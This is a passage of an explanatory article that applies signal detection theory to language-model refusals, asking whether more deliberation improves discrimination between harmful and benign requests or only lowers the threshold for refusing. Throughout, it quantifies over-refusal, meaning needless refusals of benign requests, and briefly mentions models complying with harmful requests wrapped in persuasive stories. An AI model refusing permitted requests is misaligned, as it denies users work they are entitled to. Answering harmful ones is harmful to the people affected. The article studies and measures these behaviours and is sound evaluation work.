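# Does more deliberation make language models discriminate better, or only more cautious?

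## Why a higher refusal rate does not show better judgment

Deliberation is text that a language model generates for itself before its final answer. Developers also call it thinking or reasoning, and more of it means more computation at answering time (test-time compute). It has made models much better at mathematics and programming. It also affects their safety, because a model that deliberates longer often refuses more harmful requests or leaks less private data. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, or it may just refuse both more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, measures these two effects separately.

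Suppose a tester sends a model 400 harmful requests, which it should refuse under its developer's policy, and 400 benign requests, which it should answer. With thinking off, the model refuses 320 of the harmful requests and 40 of the benign ones. With thinking on, it refuses 360 and 80. Thinking halves the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, from 20% to 10%. (Papers on attacks against models often call this the attack success rate.) But refusals of benign requests double. Thinking prevents 40 harmful answers and causes 40 needless refusals, so the model handles 680 of the 800 requests correctly (85%) in both conditions.

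Every request in such a test ends in one of four ways. A refusal of a harmful request is a hit, and an answer to one is a miss. A refusal of a benign request is a false alarm, or over-refusal. An answer to a benign request is a correct acceptance. (Psychologists call that last outcome a "correct rejection", because their observer rejects the idea that a signal was present. For refusals the name is confusing, since the model has rejected nothing.)

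These four counts hold only two pieces of information, because the hit rate determines the miss rate and the false-alarm rate determines the rate of correct acceptances. The psychologist John Wixted makes this point in his encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), and uses a memory test to show why a tester needs both rates. A person sees 25 faces and later has to say whether each face in the test is familiar. If the test contains only those 25 faces, a person with total amnesia who says yes every time gets a perfect score. In the same way, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test set of harmful requests alone.

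### Two curves and a threshold

The theory treats the model's evidence that a request is harmful as a single number. Harmful requests score higher on average, but some benign requests sound alarming and some harmful ones sound innocent, so the scores for the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The hit rate is the share of harmful requests above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests above it.

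Lowering the threshold for refusal makes a model refuse more of the requests it should refuse and more of the requests it should answer, even though it has not become better at telling them apart. If it does become better at telling them apart, it can make fewer errors of both kinds.

Nobody can see the evidence directly, but the two rates are enough to work out the layout, provided that both curves are normal distributions with the same spread (unequal spreads need a further parameter). The tool for this is the function z. It turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve to its left, counted in standard deviations from the mean. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Spreadsheets and statistics packages have it built in. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the two quantities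 are

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The first, d' ("d-prime"), measures discriminability as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, or criterion, relative to the midpoint between those centres. With thinking off, 80% of the harmful curve is above the threshold, so the threshold is 0.84 below the harmful centre. Only 10% of the benign curve is above the threshold, so the threshold is 1.28 above the benign centre. The centres are therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 apart, which is d'. The midpoint is 1.06 above the benign centre, so the threshold is 0.22 above the midpoint, and c is +0.22.

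With thinking on, H is 0.90 and FA is 0.20, so d' is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, as before, and c is −0.22. A lower c means the model refuses on less evidence of harm. On this reading, the extra thinking lowered the threshold by 0.44 without changing the distance between the curves.

Take a different model with the same results when thinking is off. With thinking on, it also refuses 360 harmful requests, but only 17 benign ones. Its d' rises to 3.00 and its c stays at +0.22.

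| | Thinking off | Thinking on: only more cautious | Thinking on: only better at discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 320 | 360 | 360 |
| Misses | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 40 | 80 | 17 |
| Correct acceptances | 360 | 320 | 383 |
| Harmful compliance rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 92.9% |
| d' | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| c | +0.22 | −0.22 | +0.22 |

A tester who sent only the harmful requests would record the same 360 refusals for both models. The models differ only in their responses to the benign half of the requests. Real results are seldom this clear-cut, and d' and c can change together.

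Anyone comparing criteria across publications needs to check where each author puts the zero. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* measures c from the centre of the benign ("noise") curve instead of the midpoint between the two curves. By that convention, the criterion of the model that only got better at discriminating would have risen from 1.28 to 1.72, and a reader could mistake the gain in discriminability for a change in caution.

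### Why accuracy is not enough

Overall accuracy distinguishes the two models partly by luck, staying at 85% for one and rising for the other. It stayed level in the cautious case because the threshold moved from one side of the midpoint to the same distance on the other side. If the threshold had moved further, to a c of −0.80, the model would have refused 97% of the harmful requests and 40% of the benign ones. Accuracy would have dropped to 79%, with d' still at 2.12.

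Wixted gives an example with two participants in a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, for an accuracy of 84%. The other has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, for an accuracy of 74%. Both have a d' of 2.0, so their memory is equally good and their accuracy differs only because the second says yes more readily.

Language models can have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models decide whether to call an external tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over examples that needed the tool and examples that didn't. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Advice to call the tool more often would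 therefore help gemma-2-9b but harm Phi-3.5-mini.

Dong and colleagues also showed that the criterion can move separately from discriminability in these systems. They shifted a model's readiness to act by adding a direction, read from its own internal activations, while it ran. They then trained four models to imitate their own shifted copies, and the criterion moved without a significant change in discriminability. By contrast, training the models on correct answers both raised discriminability and moved the criterion.

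None of this makes a lower criterion a fault. Landy derives where an ideal observer should put the threshold, and it depends on how common each kind of case is and what each kind of error costs. Measured from the midpoint, the best criterion is

c = (1/d') × ln( (benign cases × cost of a false alarm) / (harmful cases × cost of a miss) )

In the worked case, the numbers of harmful and benign requests are equal, so the best position depends only on how bad each kind of error is. The thinking-off position, +0.22, is best if a needless refusal is about 1.6 times as bad as a harmful answer, and the thinking-on position, −0.22, is best if the harmful answer is worse by the same factor. The second judgment is easy to defend for many kinds of harm.

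Frequencies matter a good deal, though, and an evenly split test hides them. Imagine 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful. At the rates in the worked case, turning thinking on would prevent 10 harmful answers and add 9,990 needless refusals. (The real increase would probably be far smaller, since most everyday requests look nothing like the harmful ones, but the direction is right.)

Moving a criterion also takes little computation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 under prompts that put answering first, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. More explicit instructions lowered c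 further without a significant effect on d'. If extra thinking only lowers c, a developer may be able to get much the same result from a sentence or two of instructions, with less computation.

### The ROC curve

One pair of hit rate and false-alarm rate is an operating point. On a graph with false alarms along the bottom and hits up the side, the worked case has two: (0.10, 0.80) with thinking off and (0.20, 0.90) with thinking on. If the tester could move the model's criterion through every possible value while its d' stayed at 2.12, the operating points would trace a curve from the bottom left corner, where the model refuses nothing, to the top right, where it refuses everything. This is the ROC curve. The letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic". Its equation follows from the definition of d':

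H = Φ( z(FA) + d' )

where Φ undoes z, turning a position back into a proportion. A model that could not tell harmful from benign at all would lie on the straight diagonal, with equal hit and false-alarm rates. As d' grows, the curve bends towards the top left corner.

Both operating points of the cautious model lie on the same curve. The point for the model that got better at discriminating, (0.0425, 0.90), lies well above that curve. A model on the curve with the same false-alarm rate would refuse only 66% of the harmful requests instead of 90%.

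The question is whether more deliberation moves the model along its existing ROC curve or onto a higher one. To find out, a tester can trace the curve with a criterion sweep, which means varying the model's readiness to refuse while holding deliberation fixed. Psychologists do the same with people by asking for stricter or looser judgments or by changing the rewards.

The area under the curve measures discriminability on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). For bell curves of equal spread, it equals Φ(d'/√2), which is 0.93 for a d' of 2.12 and 0.98 for a d' of 3.00. Landy proves that the area is also the probability that a randomly drawn harmful request leaves the model with more evidence of harm than a randomly drawn benign one, a comparison that doesn't involve a threshold.

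### Where the theory came from, and what d' describes here

Much of the early work on signal detection came from radar research, where the problem was to tell an aircraft's echo from random noise on a receiver. The theory also draws on older work in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight is a noisy measurement, so a lighter weight will sometimes feel heavier than a heavier one. Statisticians and psychologists combined the two lines of work in the early 1950s, and in 1966 David Green and John Swets published *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, the book that most later work cites. Medical researchers adopted ROC analysis in the 1970s and 1980s to judge diagnostic tests.

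The theory applies to refusal because it requires only two kinds of case, a yes-or-no response, and evidence that comes in degrees. The observer can be a radiologist or a language model, though the sources of noise differ. Some of the noise in a person comes from the nervous system, while some of the noise in a model comes from random sampling of words. But much of the spread in the curves must come from the requests themselves, which vary in how harmful they look.

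For that reason d' describes a model's behaviour on a particular set of requests, not a fixed property of the model. If the tester replaces easy benign requests with ones that look harmful, the curves move closer together and d' falls, even though the model has not changed. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten models on 850 requests but, to limit cost, tested three commercial models on samples of only 28 to 30. Claude Opus 5.5 had a d' of 2.88 and the much smaller Gemma-4-31B had 3.02, but these values come from different requests and are weak evidence of which model discriminates better. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all the models to the same 28 requests, the absolute values of d' changed, but prompts still affected c more than d'.

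They add that d' does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm. Suppose a model recognised every harmful request but still complied whenever the request included a persuasive story. Its refusals would track harm less closely, which would lower its d' even though it still recognised the harm. In a refusal test, d' measures how well the model's behaviour separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which is what a tester wants to know for most safety purposes.

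### Ways to vary deliberation

An experiment on deliberation should change only how much the model thinks. If a setting also changes the prompt, the wording alone may move c, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts did. If it changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the tester is comparing two different models.

| Method | What the tester does | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on or off | Uses a switch in a model that has both modes | Often a few words or markers in the prompt; the weights only if the modes are separate models |
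| Effort setting | Chooses a level such as low or high | Often a line in the prompt; sometimes the length of the visible answer |
| Prompt to reason first | Adds an instruction such as "think carefully" | The wording, by design |
| Budget forcing, shorter | Cuts the thinking off after a set number of tokens | Only the marker that ends the thinking, plus any cue for a final answer |
| Budget forcing, longer | Adds "Wait" when the model tries to stop thinking | The word itself, inside the model's own reasoning |
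| Repeated sampling | Draws several answers and combines them | The rule for combining them |

Comparing a model with thinking on and off is cleanest when the same weights support both modes, as they do in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a developer can select the mode with a flag in the message or turn thinking off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3 models are trained to respond directly after that empty block. The model's input is then almost the same in both conditions.

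Other switches for thinking can also change the prompt. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of quick decisions about images, video and other media, compared thinking off with a condition that used the thinking prompt but left the thought empty. The two prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models, but the thinking prompt has an extra line that sets the effort for Qwen3.8-27B and an extra flag for the Gemma 4 models. Qwen3.8-27B, the Gemma 4 models and a relative of Gemma 4 were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video with the empty thought than with thinking off. No thinking took place in either condition, so the difference must come from the prompt.

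Comparing an ordinary model with a separately trained reasoning model is even riskier, because a difference in refusals could come from any part of their training. Dong and colleagues found that two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had criteria on opposite sides of zero.

Effort settings are now the usual control in commercial models. OpenAI offers levels from none to max, depending on the model. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its thinking levels as relative guidelines with no guaranteed number of tokens. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the level is a phrase in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The effort value in Anthropic's Claude models also becomes part of the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. Anthropic's *Effort* adds that the setting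 affects all of the model's output, including visible text and tool calls, and that users cannot turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5.

Claude also determines for each request whether to think and for how long, so within a single effort level, harder requests tend to get longer reasoning traces. A tester who compares refusals after long traces with refusals after short ones is partly comparing hard requests with easy ones. The sound method is to compare settings on the same full set of requests and record how many thinking tokens each setting produced.

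Prompting a model to reason first is the easiest method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. "Think carefully before responding" is meant to elicit more thought, but the model may also take it as a sign that there is something to be careful about. Anthropic warns that the effect of such phrases can depend on their exact wording, and that a phrase meant to discourage thinking does not reliably reduce it on Claude Haiku 5.5.

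Budget forcing controls how long a model thinks without changing the user's prompt. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1*, using a model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples. To shorten the thinking, they inserted the marker that ends it, which makes the model give its current best answer. To lengthen it, they blocked that marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its thinking. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

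Forcing extra thinking raised the model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems. The gains levelled off after about six uses of "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses two later variants. One adds "Wait" a chosen number of times with no other limit on length. The other keeps adding it until the thinking reaches an exact number of tokens.

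For a test of refusals, cutting a model's reasoning short is cleaner than prolonging it with "Wait". That word hints at doubt, which could lead a model that was about to answer a request to refuse it, or the reverse. In *S1Arena-MM*, the model writes one thought of up to 2,048 tokens without seeing any budget. The experimenters then cut that thought at several lengths, from zero upwards, and record the model's decision at each, so only the length of the thought varies. This design requires control over the model's raw output, which in practice mostly means using open-weight models. A thought that stops mid-sentence may also be unlike anything the model was trained on.

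Repeated sampling uses more computation without making any single thought longer. Muennighoff and colleagues call this parallel scaling, in contrast to sequential scaling, where later steps build on earlier ones. The prompt and the weights stay the same, but the rule for combining the answers can act as a criterion of its own. Suppose a model refuses a benign request 20% of the time. Refusing when any of five independent samples is a refusal raises that rate to 67%, while following the majority of the five lowers it to 6%. For a harmful request that the model refuses 80% of the time, the rate rises to nearly 100% under the "any" rule and 94% under the majority rule. Majority voting averages out some of the sampling noise and improves discrimination on both requests, while the "any" rule mostly makes the system more likely to refuse.

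## How extra thinking could change discrimination, caution or both

A single long reasoning trace could cancel random errors, much as a majority vote does, if the model in effect assesses the request several times and its final answer averages those assessments. Thinking could also reveal something that a quick assessment missed. It could make the model more likely to refuse requests of every kind, or more confident in a verdict it would have reached anyway. It could also change nothing, if the model had settled on its answer before it started reasoning. These possibilities imply different changes in the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

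### Averaging out noise

Treat each look at a request as a score, made up of the average for its group (harmful or benign) plus an error. The errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two looks at the same request have correlation r. The sum of k errors then has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ², where the second term comes from the errors that the looks share. Dividing the sum by k gives the average and divides the variance by k²:

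variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Averaging leaves the centres of the two curves where they were and only narrows the curves. Since d' is the distance between the centres divided by the spread (the square root of the variance),

d' after k looks = d' after one look × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

As k grows, the multiplier approaches 1/√r.

| Looks (k) | Multiplier, r = 0 | Multiplier, r = 0.5 | Multiplier, r = 0.9 |
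|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.37 | 1.05 |
| No limit | No ceiling | 1.41 | 1.05 |

If the errors in two looks are unrelated, combining the looks raises a d' of 2.12 to 3.00. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, d' only approaches 3.00 as the number of looks grows without limit.

The correlation r is probably high for refusals, because much of the error comes from the request itself. A novelist's question about poisons, for example, sounds alarming every time the model reads it. In the formula, r is the share of the spread that comes from the requests, and only the rest, which comes from random sampling, can average out. A tester can roughly estimate r by running the same requests several times at one setting. If the verdicts rarely change between runs, averaging can't explain a large gain from thinking. Within a single trace, r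 is probably even higher, because each sentence builds on the ones before it.

If the threshold stays fixed on the evidence scale, averaging multiplies z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate) by the same factor. For a model that starts with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, a factor of 1.41 gives 88% hits and 3.5% false alarms. But averaging also raises the error rate on requests that the model usually gets wrong. If the model refuses 60% of a set of benign requests because they look alarming, the same factor raises that to 64%.

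### New evidence, a moved threshold, or neither

Thinking can do more than average if it brings in new evidence. The model may recall that its policy allows general facts about toxicology, or infer from the rest of the message that the user really is writing a novel. That removes some of the error that every quick look shares, so the ceiling of 1/√r no longer applies. If the new evidence is independent of the old and the model weighs both well, the squares of their d' values add up: two sources with a d' of 2.12 each give 3.00 together. (Thinking can also produce bad evidence, such as an innocent story that the model invents for a harmful request, and then d' falls.)

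New evidence may not help equally with benign and harmful requests. Suppose it only clears benign requests, so false alarms fall from 10% to 3% while hits stay at 80%. Then d' rises to 2.72, but c also rises, from +0.22 to +0.52, even though the threshold is unchanged. If the evidence only exposes disguised harmful requests, d' rises and c falls. A change in c alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its standards.

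A shift in caution alone moves z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate) by the same amount in the same direction. Thinking about what could go wrong might lower the threshold for refusing, or it might make every request seem slightly more harmful without changing the threshold. Both would affect the two rates in the same way, so the rates can't be used to distinguish them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, similarly warn that when people judge headlines, a measured change in bias can come from a shift in either the criterion or the evidence. For most safety purposes the distinction doesn't matter, since the user gets the same refusals either way.

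Self-doubt can reduce discrimination, which is worse than shifting the threshold. Suppose a prompt to reconsider randomly turns one in ten of the model's intended answers into refusals. Hits rise from 80% to 82% and false alarms from 10% to 19%. The model refuses more but discriminates less well, with d' falling to 1.79, because the reversals have nothing to do with harm.

Thinking could also push confidence to the extremes. A model that would have put the probability of harm at 0.6 may put it at 0.99 after reasoning to a verdict, and one that would have put it at 0.4 may end at 0.01. If the model refuses above 0.5, every decision stays the same. But an operator can no longer make the model stricter or looser by moving the threshold, because almost no scores remain in the middle. If every score becomes 0 or 1, the ROC curve reduces to one point joined to the corners by straight lines. The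 area under those lines is (1 + H − FA)/2, which is 0.85 for the worked case, compared with 0.93 for the full curve. Some safety classifiers that reason before they label seem to show this polarisation.

Finally, some evidence from the internals of reasoning models suggests that the decision may come before the thinking. The trace would then only justify that decision. Apart from sampling noise, both rates should stay the same, as should the verdicts on individual requests. Comparing individual verdicts is a stricter check, because equal rates can hide many reversals in opposite directions.

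The table shows how each route would change a model that starts with an 80% hit rate, a 10% false-alarm rate, a d' of 2.12 and a c of +0.22.

| What thinking does | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages two unrelated looks | 88% | 3.5% | 3.00 | +0.31 |
| Finds evidence that clears benign requests | 80% | 3% | 2.72 | +0.52 |
| Finds evidence that exposes harmful requests | 92% | 10% | 2.69 | −0.06 |
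| Lowers the threshold | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Turns one answer in ten into a refusal at random | 82% | 19% | 1.79 | −0.02 |
| Pushes confidence to the extremes | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Justifies a decision already made | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |

A model may take several of these routes at once, so it is easier to rule routes out from a pattern in the rates than to identify one.

### How people trade time for accuracy

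Signal detection theory doesn't explain how long a decision takes. Psychologists use sequential-sampling models for that. The best known is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. In this model, a person's running total of evidence starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each response. Each moment adds the drift, a small push toward the correct boundary, plus random noise. When the total reaches a boundary, the person gives the corresponding response. Wixted notes that neuroscientists have linked this kind of accumulation to activity in frontal and parietal brain regions.

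For refusals, put "refuse" at the upper boundary and "answer" at the lower one, each at a distance b from the starting point. Harmful requests drift upwards at rate v and benign ones downwards at the same rate. With the noise variance set to 1 per unit of time, the probability of reaching the correct boundary is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vb))

Take values that give 80% correct. Doubling b raises that to 94% and makes the average decision almost three times as long. Hits go up and false alarms go down, even though each moment of evidence is no better than before. The decision-maker has simply waited for more of it. (Psychologists call wide boundaries "response caution". That means reluctance to commit either way, and has nothing to do with a preference for refusing.)

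With the original boundaries and a starting bias that puts the total halfway towards "refuse", hits rise from 80% to 93% and false alarms from 20% to 47%, with little change in d'. Refusals come quickly, while answers take more than twice as long as refusals because the total has further to travel. A long deliberation before an answer could therefore reflect wide boundaries and careful weighing, a start close to refusal, or a hard case. Halving the drift, which makes the case harder, lengthens the average decision by about a tenth and cuts accuracy to 67%.

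Part of this carries over to language models. A reasoning trace grows piece by piece, later pieces can change the balance, and the model eventually stops and commits to an answer. Cutting the thinking off at a fixed length is most like giving a person a deadline. With a deadline and no boundaries, d' in the accumulation model grows with the square root of time, as in the averaging formula with r = 0.

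The analogy is weakest on noise, which the drift-diffusion model treats as independent from one moment to the next. A language model reads its own earlier text before it writes more, so a first sentence that leans towards refusal can make the rest lean that way too. A person watching a faint light also receives more evidence over time, whereas a language model has the whole request before it begins, and more thinking can only work on that request or recall what the model learned in training. The language model also has no known equivalent of the decision boundary. Training influences when it stops thinking, and a tester who keeps it thinking beyond that point is doing something that the standard drift-diffusion model doesn't describe.

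### What happened when people deliberated

Research on false headlines offers the closest human parallel. In a comparison with refusals, rejecting a false headline counts as a hit and rejecting a true one counts as a false alarm.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked people to judge each headline twice. Participants had seven seconds to give their first answer, while also holding a pattern of five dots in memory. They then answered again with no time limit and no dots to remember. A separate group judged each headline once, without either constraint. The main experiment had 1,012 participants, who each saw 16 political headlines. A pre-test with neutral headlines had 623 participants.

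Deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. The regression coefficient for the second answer was −0.38, and its interaction with truth was +0.36. If false headlines are the baseline, as the lack of change for true ones suggests, the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third, while the odds for a true one barely changed. If disbelieving a false headline is a hit and disbelieving a true one is a false alarm, hits rose and false alarms barely changed, similar to the table's row for evidence that exposes harmful requests. Comparing the hurried first answers with those from the group that answered once gave a similar interaction, 0.34, so seeing each headline twice can't fully explain the result.

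Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used signal detection to test the same question. They gave 760 people 16 true and 16 false headlines, and half the participants had only six seconds for each. Discrimination, on a scale comparable to d', was 1.44 without the limit and 1.17 with it. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, to almost the same degree (−0.39 and −0.34, with a credible interval for the difference that includes zero). Here deliberation improved discrimination without adding caution. But both experiments compare rushed thinking with ordinary thinking, so neither shows what would happen if people had to think for ten times as long as they wanted, which is closer to what a large thinking budget does.

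Training against fake news has worked less well. In the browser game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes spreading misinformation, on the theory that a small dose of it protects them against later exposure. Early evaluations found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game. Participants had rated headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing, so the reanalysis could treat each point on the scale as a threshold and plot a full ROC curve.

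In one study of 96 players, the area under the curve rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which is well within chance, while their bias towards calling things false rose from 0.07 to 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. In another, the area stayed at 0.88 while bias went from −0.16 to +0.14. The players had mostly become more suspicious of news in general. Some studies were exceptions. In a sample of 13,564 players, for example, the area rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the researchers had made up the false headlines and taken the true ones from major news events, which made them easy to tell apart.

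Researchers still dispute whether psychological inoculation against misinformation improves people's discrimination or only makes them more cautious. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discrimination with no added bias. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 come from the same extended research group, so pooling them would not remove a flaw shared by their materials.

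One such flaw is easy to repeat with language models. An Indian study of *Bad News*, with 1,002 participants, found a clear gain in discrimination, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the later headlines may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a very small effect, but it had ample power to detect one as large as the original.

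### A procedure that looked more careful

Research on police line-ups shows how long a field can misread hit and false-alarm rates. Witnesses see all the faces together in a simultaneous line-up, whereas in a sequential one they see and decide on one face at a time, which sounds more deliberate. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, 2012) starts from the averages of earlier studies. Witnesses picked the guilty suspect in 52% of simultaneous line-ups and 44% of sequential ones, and an innocent suspect in 28% and 15%. Many researchers preferred the sequential method because its ratio of hits to false alarms was higher, at 2.9 against 1.9.

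But that ratio goes up whenever people become more reluctant to choose. Mickes and colleagues took data from a single simultaneous procedure and counted only the identifications that witnesses made with at least 90% confidence. The ratio jumped from 9 to 43, with the same witnesses and the same memories. As for the two pairs of averages, they were compatible with the sequential method being better, with its being worse, or with a mere shift in the criterion. (The simple formula for d' doesn't settle it, because a witness chooses among six or so faces and does not give one yes or no.)

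So they ran three experiments with a filmed laptop theft and used confidence ratings to trace the curves. Among 598 students, the area under the relevant part of the curve was 0.13 for simultaneous line-ups and 0.09 for sequential ones. Two online experiments found differences in the same direction, but they were not significant. Wixted and Mickes (2025), *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, report the same gap in larger data. A laboratory study of 6,230 people gave d' values of 1.96 for simultaneous and 1.69 for sequential line-ups. For 348 real witnesses in Houston, the values were 2.93 and 2.03. The Houston values come from a fitted model, because nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty.

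Others doubt that witnesses' memory signals are worse in a sequential line-up than in a simultaneous one. A simulation in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* gave both procedures identical memory strengths and still produced different curves, because a witness whose first "yes" is final may pick an innocent face before the guilty one appears. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* reports no systematic difference in underlying discriminability once the model includes that rule. The objection applies more to the 2012 experiments, in which only the first "yes" counted, than to the later data, in which witnesses could see every face and choose again.

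A language model could make the same mistake. If it goes through a request looking for risks and refuses at the first one it finds, it never weighs the reassuring detail at the end. Its measured d' could then fall with longer thinking, even though it reads each detail as well as before.

### When more caution is right

None of the precedents says how cautious anyone ought to be. The formula for the best criterion does, and Landy derives it by comparing expected values. Refusing is the better choice when the probability that the request is harmful, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is benign, times the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the evidence. Refuse when

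likelihood ratio > (share benign × cost of a false alarm) / (share harmful × cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common this level of evidence is among harmful requests than among benign ones. For two bell curves of equal spread, its logarithm is d' times the distance above the midpoint, so taking logarithms and dividing by d' gives the formula for the best c.

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The right-hand side is then 0.999 / (0.001 × 100), or about 10, so the model should refuse only when the evidence is at least about ten times as likely to appear in a harmful request as in a benign one.

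| At the best threshold | d' = 2 | d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| c | +1.15 | +0.77 |
| Hits | 44% | 77% |
| False alarms | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, per 100,000 requests | 56 | 23 |
| Benign requests refused, per 100,000 requests | about 1,570 | about 1,170 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | about 7,170 | about 3,490 |

At a d' of 2, the best policy answers more than half of the harmful requests, so it would score very badly on a test set of only harmful requests. Refusing more of them would add more loss from needless refusals than it would prevent from harmful answers. Better discrimination halves the total loss.

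The best c also falls as d' rises, from +1.15 to +0.77, even though the rule is still to refuse at a likelihood ratio of ten. A tester who saw those two values might mistake the fall for extra caution, when thinking had only made the model more accurate.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, the required ratio drops to about 1. At a d' of 2, the best threshold then gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Per 100,000 requests, a model that stayed at the old threshold would do as much harm as about 57,600 false alarms, compared with about 31,700 for the more cautious model. Shifting the threshold removes 45% of the harm with no gain in discrimination.

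Airport baggage screeners and radiologists face this conflict. Bombs and tumours are rare, which favours a high threshold for reporting one, but missing one can do serious harm, which favours a low threshold. Landy cites evidence that people set this threshold badly when one kind of case is much rarer than the other.

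## Choosing the requests and scoring the answers

The tester's choice of requests, and of which answers count as refusals, determines much of what d' means. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for help with protein design. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8% of the requests about ordinary human proteins and 17.0% of those that set the same tasks for toxins and dangerous pathogens. It refused 96.0% of the time on 15 further requests that openly aimed at harm. With the ordinary-protein requests as the benign set in both cases, d' is 0.82 for the toxin and pathogen requests and 3.53 for the openly harmful ones.

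The criterion c also differs, at +1.36 and +0.01, even though the model and the benign requests are the same. This is because c is measured from a midpoint that shifts when the harmful requests are more blatant.

### How hard to make the requests

The choice of benign requests matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. To collect refusals for a study of persuasion, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 requests from public test sets to six models in August 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 97.8% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, 1.6% of the benign requests in XSTest, and 45.2% of those in FalseReject. Its d' is therefore 4.16 when the benign requests come from XSTest and 2.13 when they come from FalseReject.

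Thinking can also remove few errors when the requests are easy. Suppose it raises d' by 0.5, shared equally between the two kinds of request. A model that starts at 80% hits and 20% false alarms would go from 50 needless refusals in 250 benign requests to about 34. A model that starts at 99% and 1% would go from two or three to about one, a change too small to distinguish from chance. When needless refusals are rare, single requests also affect d' too much. Going from one refusal in 250 to two lowers d' by 0.24, while going from 50 to 51 lowers it by 0.014. With no needless refusals, the formula gives an infinite d'.

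Ideally, the model should make a fair number of errors of both kinds on the requests when thinking is off. The two halves of the set should also resemble each other in topic, length and vocabulary, or the model can tell them apart without judging harm. Weidener and colleagues checked that their benign and riskier requests had similar lengths and that no technical term appeared in only one group.

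### The over-refusal test sets

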